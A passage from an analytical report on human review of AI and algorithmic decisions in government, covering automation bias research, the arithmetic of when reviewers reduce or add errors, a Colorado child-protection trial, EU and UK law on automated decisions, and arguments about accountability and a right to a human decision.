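Anyone could have found the mistake by looking up the fixture, so the case resembles weak automation bias. But the chief inspector of constabulary, Sir Andy Cooke, also found that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, had influenced how the force handled the intelligence. The false match was one of several inaccuracies, and the police might have recommended a ban without it. One case can't show how often people miss such errors, but they missed this one in a document that officials knew would affect thousands of people and attract public attention.

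### What reduces automation bias

Some obvious remedies have done little. In Beck and colleagues' study, offering participants a bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that asking the AI to explain itself doesn't reliably help either, and can increase trust in a wrong recommendation. In the Pakistani trial, participants still showed a large effect after a 20-hour course, although the course may have helped somewhat, since the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

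Researching an AI's answers can also backfire. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told people that an AI was usually but not always right, and let them check its answers online. Participants were more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. In another experiment, 192 participants discussed difficult questions with an AI that was right 75% of the time. Half of them first read its arguments for both possible answers, which made them more accurate when the AI was wrong but gave no overall advantage.

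Warnings about specific cases have shown more promise. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians with AI training could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1 while diagnosing six fictional patients. The advice contained deliberate errors in three cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. Each rating averaged the scores given by three language models from different families. Physicians who saw these warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

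This gain is useful, but the interval is wide and the researchers planted the errors themselves. The other three models had not made those errors and could often be expected to notice them. But when all the models make the same mistake, the light may be green for a wrong answer, which could make a physician less careful than he would have been without the light.

An office can also have staff reach their own conclusion before they see the AI's. Ziadeh and Knoche report that people rely on AI more when they see its recommendation first, and that using it to test an opinion they have already formed can lead to more accurate decisions. But the pathology experiment shows that some experts will still abandon a correct judgment. Working through every claim first also takes up most of the time the AI was supposed to save. The office might therefore reserve this method for refusals or a random sample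 of claims.

Changing what the AI displays would cost less. According to research that Jovchevski and colleagues cite, bias tends to be stronger when a system recommends a particular action than when it only supports the analysis. The benefits system could show the warehouse worker's pay for each of the three months next to the limit, without the word "refuse". Jovchevski and colleagues also propose tools that add friction, so that an official has to reflect before accepting a recommendation. But Beck's results suggest that such a tool could have the opposite effect if it makes overriding the AI more work than agreeing with it.

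In Beck and colleagues' experiment, participants' attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than any demographic characteristic did, and sceptics found more errors and were more accurate overall. An office that staffs its review team with volunteers who are enthusiastic about the new system may therefore be choosing the people least likely to find its mistakes. But the experiment didn't change anyone's attitude, so it can't show that making enthusiasts more sceptical would improve their work.

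An office can test whichever measures it adopts by planting known errors in its caseworkers' ordinary files, as the researchers did, and removing those files before any letter goes out. With 100 planted errors, it could estimate the share its staff miss to within about ten percentage points. It could also put different claimants' names on otherwise identical files to see whether staff correct the AI more readily for some claimants than for others.

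## Whether human review improves the final decision

A caseworker who reviews an AI's decisions can correct wrong ones but can also overturn correct ones. Research on automation bias mostly measures the errors that reviewers let through. To know whether review helps, an office also has to count the errors that reviewers add.

### The arithmetic of review

Let e be the AI's error rate, d the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of its correct outputs that he wrongly overrides. The final error rate is

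e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f.

Suppose an AI decides 1,000 housing benefit claims and gets 100 of them wrong. A reviewer who corrects 30% of the errors leaves 70. If he also wrongly overrides 5% of the 900 correct decisions, he adds 45. The office ends up with 115 wrong decisions, so his review has raised the error rate from 10% to 11.5%.

Review reduces the number of errors only if

d / f > (1 − e) / e.

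For human review to reduce errors, the reviewer must be more than 9 times as likely to override a wrong output as a correct one when the AI is wrong 10% of the time, and more than 49 times as likely when it is wrong 2% of the time. Correct outputs greatly outnumber wrong ones, so even a small rate of mistaken overrides produces many errors.

The table compares this reviewer with a better one, who corrects 60% of the AI's errors and wrongly overrides 3% of its correct outputs.

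| AI's error rate | d/f must exceed | Final error rate, first reviewer (d/f = 6) | Final error rate, better reviewer (d/f = 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 18.0% | 10.4% |
| 10% | 9 | 11.5% | 6.7% |
| 5% | 19 | 8.3% | 4.9% |
| 2% | 49 | 6.3% | 3.7% |

The better reviewer is valuable while the AI is wrong 10% of the time. If a new version is wrong only 2% of the time, he nearly doubles its errors, even though he works exactly as well as before. (The earlier calculation of what checking costs assumed that checkers never overturn a correct decision, so it was generous to review.)

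Counting errors equally can also make review look worse than it is. Suppose the first reviewer sees only refusals, and 100 of 1,000 refusals are wrong. At the earlier figures of £1,600 for a wrongful refusal and £400 for a wrongful grant, the errors cost £160,000 without review. Review leaves 70 wrongful refusals and adds 45 wrongful grants, which together cost £130,000. Even if each review costs £20, the total loss falls by £10,000, although the number of errors rises from 100 to 115.

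### When people do worse than the AI alone

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which 50 US physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. The group with GPT-4 had a median score of 76% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for the others, and the difference could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%.

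The trial took place in late 2023, so it is weak evidence of how good AI is now. But it does show that people can gain almost nothing from access to a system that outperforms them. This may be partly because the researchers had carefully refined their instructions to GPT-4, while the physicians had to devise their own questions. The estimate of GPT-4's lead over physicians working without it is also very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 2 to 30 percentage points.

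*Putting a Human in the Loop*, by Sele and Chugunova, tested what happens when people may change an algorithm's answer. In the experiment, 292 students at ETH Zurich predicted strangers' maths test results from short profiles. They could use an estimate from a statistical model or one from another person, which the researchers had chosen to be almost identical to the model's. Students chose the model 66% of the time when they had to accept the estimate unchanged, and 7 percentage points more often when they could adjust it.

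The adjustments made the final predictions less accurate, though for the model's estimates alone the loss was not statistically significant. More worryingly, students were less likely to adjust estimates with large errors than those with small errors, and they made smaller changes when they did. Reviewers who behaved this way would help claimants least when the estimate was badly wrong. However, the students were not experts and had little information beyond the profile.

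Experienced officials can do harm too when they override an algorithm. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, cites evidence that judges in several US jurisdictions often rejected an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant, which increased detention. Judges also tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. But some judges improve on the algorithm, as the best 10% did in the bail research by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang that Sunstein cites.

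A newer experiment suggests that the form of the AI's advice matters. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 cases. Some worked without AI, while others saw a single diagnosis from GPT-4, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. The other two formats produced no clear improvement.

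When GPT-4's first choice was wrong, doctors who saw a list of alternative diagnoses gave the same wrong diagnosis 63% to 80% of the time, depending on whether GPT-4's explanation was sound. Doctors who saw its step-by-step reasoning did so about 30% of the time. These rates are based on few cases, since GPT-4 was wrong in only 4 of the 20 cases when it gave its reasoning and 7 when it gave a list. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases in which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, the reasoning no longer had a significant effect. Some of its apparent benefit may therefore have come from GPT-4 giving more accurate answers in that format.

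### A child protection trial where people and an algorithm did better together

The best evidence in favour of keeping people involved comes from a county in Colorado, where teams of about five social workers meet each weekday to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. They can investigate only about 30%. Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, randomly chose the households for which the teams could see an algorithm's risk score (1 to 20). The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports.

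The score predicted whether the authorities would place a child in foster care within two years. It relied mainly on the family's past contact with child protection and did not factor in the new allegation. The teams didn't have to consult it, but their notes mention the score in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

Children whose teams had the tool later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, or about 0.03 fewer per child. If the tool had no effect, chance would produce a difference this large about 7% of the time, so the result narrowly misses the usual 5% standard for statistical significance. An index of six hospital measures linked to maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which just meets that standard. The researchers chose the six measures in advance, but not how to combine them.

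The teams achieved this by choosing different children to investigate. They did not investigate more families, or more of the children with high scores. The children they decided not to investigate came to less harm than those whom teams without the tool had passed over. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% without the tool.

It would be easy to conclude that the people outperformed the algorithm, but the trial never let the algorithm decide alone. State law requires an investigation for some allegations, whatever the child's score. Grimon and Mills therefore estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. They used the children whose teams had no access to the tool, and treated them in three ways:

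- Where the algorithm's choice matched the workers' choice, the researchers used what actually happened to the child.
- Where the workers had investigated and the algorithm would not have, they assumed that the child would have been no worse off without the investigation. This favours the algorithm.
- Where only the algorithm would have investigated, they tried a range of assumptions about how much an investigation would have helped.

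Under realistic assumptions, workers with the tool did better than the algorithm alone, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the paper's abstract overstates the conclusion. The estimate still doesn't support removing the workers. The algorithm alone would also have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children than the workers did, with no sign that this would have reduced harm to them more.

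The researchers also considered a milder rule under which the county would have to investigate every child with a very high score. When teams worked without the tool, the children with a score of 20 whom they didn't investigate came to much more harm than average, so the rule might have helped. Once teams could see the score, the uninvestigated children in this group came to only slightly more harm than average, because the teams had already found most of the children the rule was meant to catch.

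### What gave the social workers their advantage

The workers had heard the allegation, and they knew that the algorithm's score did not take it into account. Their training taught them, for example, that they had to investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the child had no history of contact, and that they should not investigate a new report that did not describe abuse or neglect, even if the child had a long history.

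The score seems to have saved the teams effort that they could use on the allegation. Teams with the tool were more likely to mention siblings or custody in their notes and to distinguish past events from new ones. Almost all the benefit came from complicated reports, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty. Deciding as a group may also have helped, but the trial had no individual decision-makers for comparison.

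This fits a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and others. According to Grimon and Mills, it suggests that people and AI are more likely to do better together when the people have greater expertise in the task and know where that expertise lies. The GPT-4 trial was nearly the opposite situation, because GPT-4 did better than the physicians on the same written cases. In the Wisconsin bail trial, a person again had something to contribute, since the judge made fewer errors than the risk score would have made alone.

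A caseworker has this kind of advantage if they can telephone the warehouse worker's employer and ask about the double payment, but not if they only read the AI's summary of the payroll record for a few minutes. The Colorado result also depends on an algorithm that was deliberately given limited information. A language model that also read the allegation would take away part of the Colorado workers' advantage, though it might make better predictions. Grimon and Mills argue that giving an algorithm more data isn't always better when people have the final say, because having information the algorithm lacks reminds workers that their own judgment matters.

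The trial also tested advice rather than review, because the tool never proposed a decision for the workers to approve or override. The tool's success is a good argument for giving officials a well-designed aid, but a much weaker one for letting an AI decide and asking officials to catch its mistakes.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

Many laws nevertheless rely on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes. Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, including laws, proposals and guidance documents. Twenty restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

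Green argues that none of these policies gives reliable protection. An agency can avoid a restriction on solely automated decisions by having someone approve each output without reading the file. Officials with discretion can override the algorithm in harmful ways as well as helpful ones. The policies that call for meaningful involvement don't define it, but they suggest that a reviewer should be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and consider all the relevant information. Green replies that most high-stakes systems already allow disagreement, and that neither explanations nor training eliminates automation bias.

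The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in 1983. An institution automates a task because the machine does it better than people, then asks those people to check the machine. This is a serious problem for predictions, where the reviewer has no better way of knowing the answer than the machine does, but less so where checking is easier than deciding. A caseworker may need twenty minutes to find the rule and the payslips for a claim, but once the AI has set them out, he can check in one minute whether it averaged pay over the right three months.

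Green's second objection is that oversight requirements make faulty systems acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court worried about errors and bias in the COMPAS risk tool but allowed courts to consider its scores in sentencing, partly because judges could disregard them. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that he would have received the same one without the score. Green points out that a tool can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences. If the court didn't trust the tool without a judge's supervision, it needed evidence that supervision would correct the tool's errors.

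It is harder to show how often a promise of human oversight leads governments to adopt systems they would otherwise have rejected. The Zurich experiment gives some support for this effect, since students were more willing to use the algorithm when they could adjust it, even though their adjustments did not improve the results. Green also argues that oversight policies let agencies and suppliers shift the blame to junior staff, which weakens accountability even if the reviewers do their job well.

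The Colorado trial gives reason to think the first objection has exceptions. Green himself mentions child protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of a similar tool's errors, and he accepts that algorithmic advice can make people's predictions more accurate. The evidence supports the narrower claim that a legislator can't assume review will work merely because the reviewer is competent.

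If review fails, an institution could remove either the reviewer or the AI. Green wants governments to stop using an algorithm if they wouldn't trust it to run without oversight. A supporter of delegation could use the same evidence to argue for letting an accurate AI decide alone. If only error rates mattered, the choice would depend on whether the AI alone makes fewer errors than caseworkers alone. Some people would still want a person to make the decision, for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

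### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates systems it classes as high-risk, including some used in asylum, education and criminal proceedings. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop such systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, and to enable those people to stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills.

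These duties are not yet in force. An amending law of July 2026 moved the obligations for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, identify a mismatch in this division of duties. The provider must enable reviewers to be aware of the bias, but the bias occurs in the deployer's office, where workload and incentives influence how carefully people check. A provider could put an excellent warning on every screen but couldn't stop a manager from allowing only two minutes per file. The duty would also be difficult to enforce, because showing that a reviewer was biased often requires knowing what an unbiased reviewer would have decided. They suggest that the technical standards that will spell out the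 Act's requirements should refer to current research on how people work with AI, and that both providers and deployers should be accountable.

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, gives a more practical analysis in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It adopts four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research. The reviewer needs a way to intervene, enough information to judge the output, real authority to override it, and the intention to protect the people affected.

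A Polish system that sorted jobseekers into three groups between 2014 and 2019 shows how an office can fail to meet these conditions. The rules let advisers change a jobseeker's group, but advisers had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some managers discouraged or forbade changes. The fourth condition can go unmet even when reviewers are free to act. The European Commission's research service studied 1,400 recruitment and lending professionals and found that they were no more inclined to follow a fair AI's recommendations than an unfair one's, and that they tended to put their company's interests before fairness.

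Meeting the four conditions makes good review possible, but an office still has to check whether its reviewers are doing it well. The rate at which they agree with the AI does not show this by itself. The EDPS reports that Spanish police followed a domestic violence risk tool in 95% of cases, and suggests that this raises questions about their independence. According to Green, a decision may count as solely automated under European and British guidance if people agree with the system too often. But if an AI is right 98% of the time, a perfect reviewer will agree with it 98% of the time. If the office expected him to override 5% of its outputs, he could only do so by making at least three mistakes in every hundred cases.

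### Reviewing only some cases

Since review helps most where the AI is often wrong, an office can do better by reviewing fewer claims. Take the first reviewer again, who raised the error rate from 10% to 11.5%. Suppose the AI can identify a doubtful fifth of claims, in which it is wrong 40% of the time, and is wrong in only 2.5% of the rest. If he reviews only the doubtful claims, the final error rate is

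0.2 × (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.05) + 0.8 × 0.025 = 8.2%.

The same person now reduces errors while reading one file in five. It might be better still to hide the AI's answer and let him decide the doubtful claims himself. This produces fewer errors if he gets less than 31% of those claims wrong.

The benefit of review depends on the AI recognising the doubtful claims. If it refers a fifth of all claims at random, the final error rate is 10.3%, slightly worse than with no review. The Princeton group found that many agents could hardly tell their failures from their successes, and the EDPS warns against assuming that a system will hand over control in unusual situations. The EDPS suggests that a welfare system should alert an official when, for example, income records conflict with what the claimant declared. Such a fixed rule would send the warehouse worker's file to a caseworker however confident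 the AI was.

Another approach is to audit a sample of decisions after the AI has made them. This takes much less staff time, but the EDPS points out that harm may already have occurred by the time an auditor reads the file, and that people outside the sample get no protection. The EDPS recommends sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low, and making sure the sample represents different groups.

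If the AI repeats a fault, checking a few files may reveal it, and the office can then correct it for everyone. If the AI's errors are erratic, checking a sample reveals the error rate but not who else received a wrong decision. Audits are therefore a good way to find repeated faults and to decide whether to keep using a system, but they are a poor substitute for an appeal.

The EDPS also discusses having a second person check the first. The effect depends on whether one person can override the AI alone or both must agree. Suppose two people like the first reviewer work independently on an AI that is wrong 10% of the time. If either can override it, they correct 51% of its errors but wrongly override almost 10% of its correct outputs, and the final error rate rises to 13.7%. If both must agree, they correct only 9% of the errors but hardly ever override a correct output, and the error rate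 falls to 9.3%. This small improvement requires paying two people, and it would be smaller if both made the same mistakes.

### Proof that review works before relying on it

Green's proposal would put the burden of proof on the agency that wants to use an algorithm. The agency would have to justify the use in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval.

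Such proof takes time, though, and evidence from another agency may not apply, as the contrast between the Colorado teams and the GPT-4 trial suggests. The agency could address both problems by running a short trial on its own cases in which the AI's outputs have no effect. Caseworkers would decide the claims as usual, while reviewers separately checked the AI's outputs.

Such a trial doesn't have to be large. When a claim can only be granted or refused, each override either corrects an error or creates one, so review reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are right. In the first example, 30 of the reviewer's 75 overrides were right, or 40%. To estimate this share, an office could have experienced staff decide the overridden claims again without seeing the AI's answer or the reviewer's. If the true share of correct overrides were 40%, about 200 overrides would usually be enough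 to show that it was below half. At 75 overrides per 1,000 claims, that would take fewer than 3,000 claims.

This test shows whether review reduces the number of errors, but not how many the reviewers missed. To measure that, the office needs to plant known errors, as it would to test for automation bias. The EDPS describes a similar method from security screening, where software inserts images of fictional threats into X-ray scans and immediately tells the operator whether he found them. This keeps operators attentive and measures their performance.

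Reviewers may be more careful in a trial than a year later with a full workload, so the office would have to keep measuring after launch. It would also have to repeat the test whenever it replaced the AI, because a reviewer must be better to improve on the decisions of a more accurate version.

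## The case against: accountability and the right to a human decision

Some critics would object to letting an AI system decide even if it made fewer mistakes than any caseworker and never repeated the same one. They argue that somebody must be able to answer for a public decision, that people are entitled to reasons they can examine, and that some decisions call for a person. Each objection is harder to dismiss when the institution knew that its system was unreliable.

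### Who answers for a wrong decision

The argument from responsibility has three premises and a conclusion:

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for a harm only if they could foresee it and had enough control to prevent it.
2. When an AI system makes a mistake, there is often nobody who could have foreseen or prevented it.
3. A public institution should not use its power in ways for which nobody can fairly answer.
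4. It should therefore not delegate decisions to such systems.

In *The responsibility gap*, Andreas Matthias (2004) defends the first two premises. With ordinary products, he says, whoever has control is responsible. If a man burns down his house while using a candle normally, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Machines that learn don't fit this division. A lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower might strand an executive on the 34th floor, so that he misses a meeting and his firm loses money. The manufacturer couldn't predict what the lift would learn, and the building's manager couldn't control it. Switching off the learning wouldn't remove the problem, because nobody can tell from a neural network's parameters how it will treat a particular case.

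Matthias doesn't accept the conclusion. He thinks modern societies can't do without such machines and must find another way to deal with the gap.

Putting a person in charge may only give the institution someone to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compares the operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone. The crumple zone protects the driver, whereas the operator takes the blame and so protects the system and the organisation behind it. Christine Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), quotes a Council of Europe report that warns that supervisors may be reluctant to intervene and have only partial control. If a caseworker with eight minutes per file confirms the warehouse worker's refusal, an inquiry will find the caseworker's name on the decision, although he chose neither the system nor the workload.

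The law can close much of the gap by making the institution strictly liable, so that it must pay for harm even if nobody was at fault. Matthias himself notes that societies already use taxes and insurance to share the cost of such accidents. Strict liability also gives an office a reason to choose the less harmful option, but only if the people it wrongs seek compensation. In an earlier example, the AI wrongly refused 11% of claims and caseworkers 5%, and each wrongful refusal cost the tenant £1,600. If the office compensated all these tenants, an average claim would cost it £185 with the AI and £150 with caseworkers, so it would keep the caseworkers. If only one in five sought compensation, the figures would be about £44 and £86, and the office would save money by choosing the AI, even though it does more harm.

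A claimant may also want someone to admit the mistake and explain it. The minister or director who chose the system can do this, as long as the institution doesn't leave it to the caseworker.

A known error rate also makes it harder to say that nobody could foresee the error. The office can't predict which claims the AI will get wrong, but at a rate of 12% it can expect about 1,200 wrong decisions in the next 10,000. Matthias thinks known limits excuse the programmer, because society has decided to accept a risky technology. That excuse doesn't cover the office, which made the decision on society's behalf. Known unreliability therefore strengthens the complaint against the institution, even though it weakens the claim that there is nobody to blame.

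An office that delegates decisions to an unreliable AI knows that some of them will be wrong, but so does an office that employs caseworkers, so this knowledge alone doesn't make delegation unjust. The office using AI should still be able to show that the alternatives were worse and that it planned for the people it expected its errors to harm. If it has set aside no money for compensation and no staff for appeals, its managers can't claim that the harm was an accident.

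### Reasons that people can examine

An institution is legitimate if it has the right to make decisions that bind people. Critics of AI in government argue:

1. Public power is legitimate only if the people subject to it can examine and dispute the reasons for its use.
2. Nobody can follow the reasoning by which many AI systems reach their outputs.
3. Extensive delegation to such systems therefore makes public power less legitimate, however good the results are.

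The philosopher John Danaher calls government by algorithm "algocracy". In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), he adapts an older objection to rule by experts, which is that people can reasonably refuse to be governed by procedures they can neither take part in nor understand, even if the experts are usually right. He worries more about opacity than secrecy, because disclosure can fix only secrecy. Even if an office published every parameter of its model, a claimant still wouldn't understand how the model reached its decision.

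Seth Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024), argues that those who govern through algorithms owe an explanation to the whole community. The warehouse worker might get a letter accurately explaining why the office refused her claim. But to judge whether the office was using its power properly, she and other voters would still need to know how the system treats everyone else and who authorised it to do so.

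Aziz Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, doubts that machines are generally more opaque than people. Neuroscientists have no accepted theory of how the brain makes decisions, and officials often give no reasons for theirs. The US Supreme Court, for example, can decline to hear a case without saying why. Stated reasons may also differ from the real ones, as they seemed to in the war crimes experiment.

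Written reasons are useful even if they leave out what the official was thinking, because they commit the office to grounds the claimant can check. The warehouse worker can send in her payslips if the letter gives her average income as the reason. A language model can write such a letter too. If the office treated a refusal as void whenever its stated reason was false, it would matter much less how the model had reached its answer. But this works only for reasons that someone can check, and a claimant can't disprove that she resembles people who committed fraud.

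Inconsistency strengthens the objection. If a system would have granted the same claim on another run, nothing about the claimant or the rules explains why she lost, so a complete explanation would have to include luck. Caseworkers are inconsistent too, but an office can often replace an erratic model with a fixed formula. If the office knows the model is inconsistent and does nothing about it, it can't give her a good reason for the denial.

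### Decisions that may need a person

Susienka argues that some decisions need a human decision-maker even if an AI system would always reach the same result as an expert. Her argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Everyone is owed recognition respect, which is the respect due to people simply as human moral agents.
2. When the stakes are high, this requires someone who understands what the decision means for this person's life to make it and take responsibility for it. She calls this bearing the moral weight.
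3. An AI system can't do this, because it lacks self-consciousness and doesn't share human vulnerability.
4. Leaving such a decision to AI therefore fails to respect the person, even if the decision is correct.

Susienka has in mind roles that already carry duties to particular people, such as a judge's duties to a defendant or a doctor's to a patient. A judge who merely reads out a sentence that software has chosen hasn't endorsed it as her own. Susienka thinks reading out the software's choice is also bad for the judge and for the law, because having to impose a harsh sentence on a real defendant may lead a judge to question whether the law is right, and she has less occasion to do so if she only passes on outputs.

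Huq doubts that human decision-makers always treat people with more dignity than machines do. In a busy welfare office, an official may judge a claimant in minutes, take a dislike to her, or discuss her failings where others can hear. A disabled man might well prefer filling in a form to telling a stranger how he uses the toilet. Susienka accepts that people who have suffered biased treatment may prefer an AI system, and she doesn't want to stop them from choosing one. This suggests that people should be able to waive their right to a human decision.

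Susienka also objects to judging people by statistics about others like them, and claims that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability. This goes too far, since a doctor who knows that a drug helps nine patients in ten has a good reason to prescribe it. But statistics are a worse basis for punishment. Huq discusses an example from the philosopher Martin Smith, in which a laptop's screen is blue nine-tenths of the time. The owner, who is out, relies on those odds to conclude that it is blue now, while a friend believes it is blue because she has just seen it. If the screen was red, the owner was unlucky, but the friend may have a problem with her eyesight.

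A fine based only on odds resembles the owner's belief, because the driver would have received it whether or not he had broken the rule. It therefore gives him no reason to obey. Huq doesn't think this supports a general right to a human decision, because governments mostly use machine learning for predictions and can also give a machine evidence about the individual.

The dignity argument is stronger when a system is known to be unreliable. An institution that lets a system with a known error rate decide alone has accepted in advance that it will wrong a certain number of people, and nobody has to believe that any particular decision is right. Criminal courts also accept that some convictions will be wrong, since they require proof beyond reasonable doubt rather than certainty, but a judge or jury must be convinced that the particular defendant is guilty before convicting.

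### Huq's right to a well-calibrated machine decision

People design every AI system and choose its data, so humans are always involved to some extent. Huq therefore takes a right to a human decision to mean that a person must consider the case after the machine has classified it. He tests this idea on Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost federal housing assistance because an automated background check had flagged her by mistake. The error was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it.

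Huq thinks we should ask whether the system was flawed, not just whether it got Taylor's case wrong. If everyone in her position could appeal to a person, some people the system had correctly refused would appeal too, and reviewers would believe some of them. He also expects wealth and education to affect who appeals.

Huq is right that appeals can add errors, but they can still do more good than harm if a wrongful refusal is much worse than a wrongful grant. The same is true of a caseworker's review of refusals.

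His evidence from sentencing is more troubling. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled that federal sentencing guidelines no longer bound judges. Differences between judges then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. The guidelines were simple rules, not machine learning, and sentences can be uniform and still unjust. Still, the episode suggests that giving people the last word can make treatment less equal. Preferring human judgment can also make decisions less accurate. In 2018 Flint, Michigan, gave in to community pressure and stopped using a machine-learning tool that was very good at locating defective water pipes. The people who took over choosing where to look found far fewer.

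Huq proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court and which would also protect due process, privacy and equality. He uses "well-calibrated" to mean more than having accurate confidence scores. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* explains that this is a claim to be treated by a well-calibrated instrument, not to a correct decision. Reviews should therefore examine how the tool performs overall and whether it can improve. Under such a right, the inconsistency and overconfidence that the Princeton group measured could be grounds for a legal challenge.

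Regular testing would do little for a claimant whom a good system has wronged. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) proposes judging a data-driven rule by how far it takes account of individual circumstances, how uncertain it is and how much harm it could do. An office could combine the two approaches by testing its system regularly and hearing appeals from people whose circumstances the system may have missed.

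Huq would also keep machines out of decisions that call for ethical judgment or involve nothing measurable to predict. He and Susienka could therefore agree about many of the most serious cases, even though he rejects a general right to a human decision.

### A parking fine, a disability benefit and a prison sentence

Suppose a council's camera records a car in a one-hour bay for 80 minutes, and software issues a £60 fine. If the software misread the number plate, the council can refund the money, and hardly anyone needs a person to be morally responsible for a £60 fine. The driver can also check the reason for the fine by looking at two timestamped photographs. The arguments against delegation are weak here, but they still have some force. If 1% of 100,000 fines are wrong, the council knows that it will fine 1,000 people wrongly, and many will pay because contesting the fine takes an afternoon.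 It therefore owes them a quick appeal. A person should hear unusual excuses, such as that the driver stayed to help someone who had collapsed.

Disability benefits are a harder case because the office has to judge how much a condition limits someone's life. A woman who can walk 50 metres on a good day may be unable to leave her bed the next morning. Solove and Matsumi (2024) warn that automated decisions often rely too much on data that is easy to quantify and leave out the rest, which changes the nature of the decision. If she is wrongly refused and goes months without a carer, back payments can't fully repair the harm. But a human assessment can be humiliating, and delay hurts her too. It would be sensible to let AI check the paperwork and grant clear cases, but to allow only a person who has heard from the claimant to refuse a claim.

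All three arguments are strongest when the decision is a prison sentence. Compensation cannot give a prisoner back the years he has lost. A sentence also expresses public condemnation, so the court should be able to justify it to him and to everyone else. The judge already has a duty to him as well. A court that let a system with known faults pass sentence would imprison some people for longer than they deserved, and nobody would have judged that they deserved it.

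Human judges also sentence some defendants too harshly, and two judges could give the same defendant very different sentences. A defendant might reasonably prefer a consistent machine. But a court can reduce this variation and still leave the decision to a judge. Software could show the judge the usual range for similar cases, and she could be required to explain any sentence outside it.

### What the law gives affected people

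Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises the decision with suitable safeguards. A benefits office would normally need the last exception, so its government can permit automatic refusals by passing a law with such safeguards. A separate EU directive has a similar rule for criminal justice, which the GDPR doesn't cover.

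Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* points out that Article 22 also provides a right to human intervention but doesn't set a standard for the review. Official guidance calls for "meaningful" review. Huq observes that this could mean reconsidering the whole decision or only checking that the correct procedure was followed, and only reconsidering the decision would help the warehouse worker.

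The word "solely" seemed to allow the rubber-stamping that Green describes, but the EU's Court of Justice made that harder in December 2023 with its judgment on SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company. SCHUFA had calculated a woman's credit score, and a lender then refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that only the lender had made a decision. The court held that producing the score was also an automated decision if the lender relied heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a company that sells fraud scores to a benefits office could be making decisions about claimants if the staff nearly always follow its scores.

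In February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court added that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles behind such a decision, and that handing over a complex formula is not enough. Article 86 of the EU AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation of the part that certain high-risk systems played in a decision. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing the rules by rewording Article 22 so that a company could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision.

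The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 goes further and generally allows automated decisions, which were previously restricted, provided that people can learn about the decision, comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, including health data, so an automated disability decision would usually face a higher legal barrier than an automated parking fine, much as the three arguments suggest it should.

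People can also ask a court to review a decision in which an official deferred to software. In *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, Kazim and Tomlinson (2023) identify several grounds for review in UK law. The official may have ignored a relevant consideration, failed to make proper inquiries, or "fettered" their discretion by following the output without thinking. When they wrote, no court had applied these principles to automation bias.

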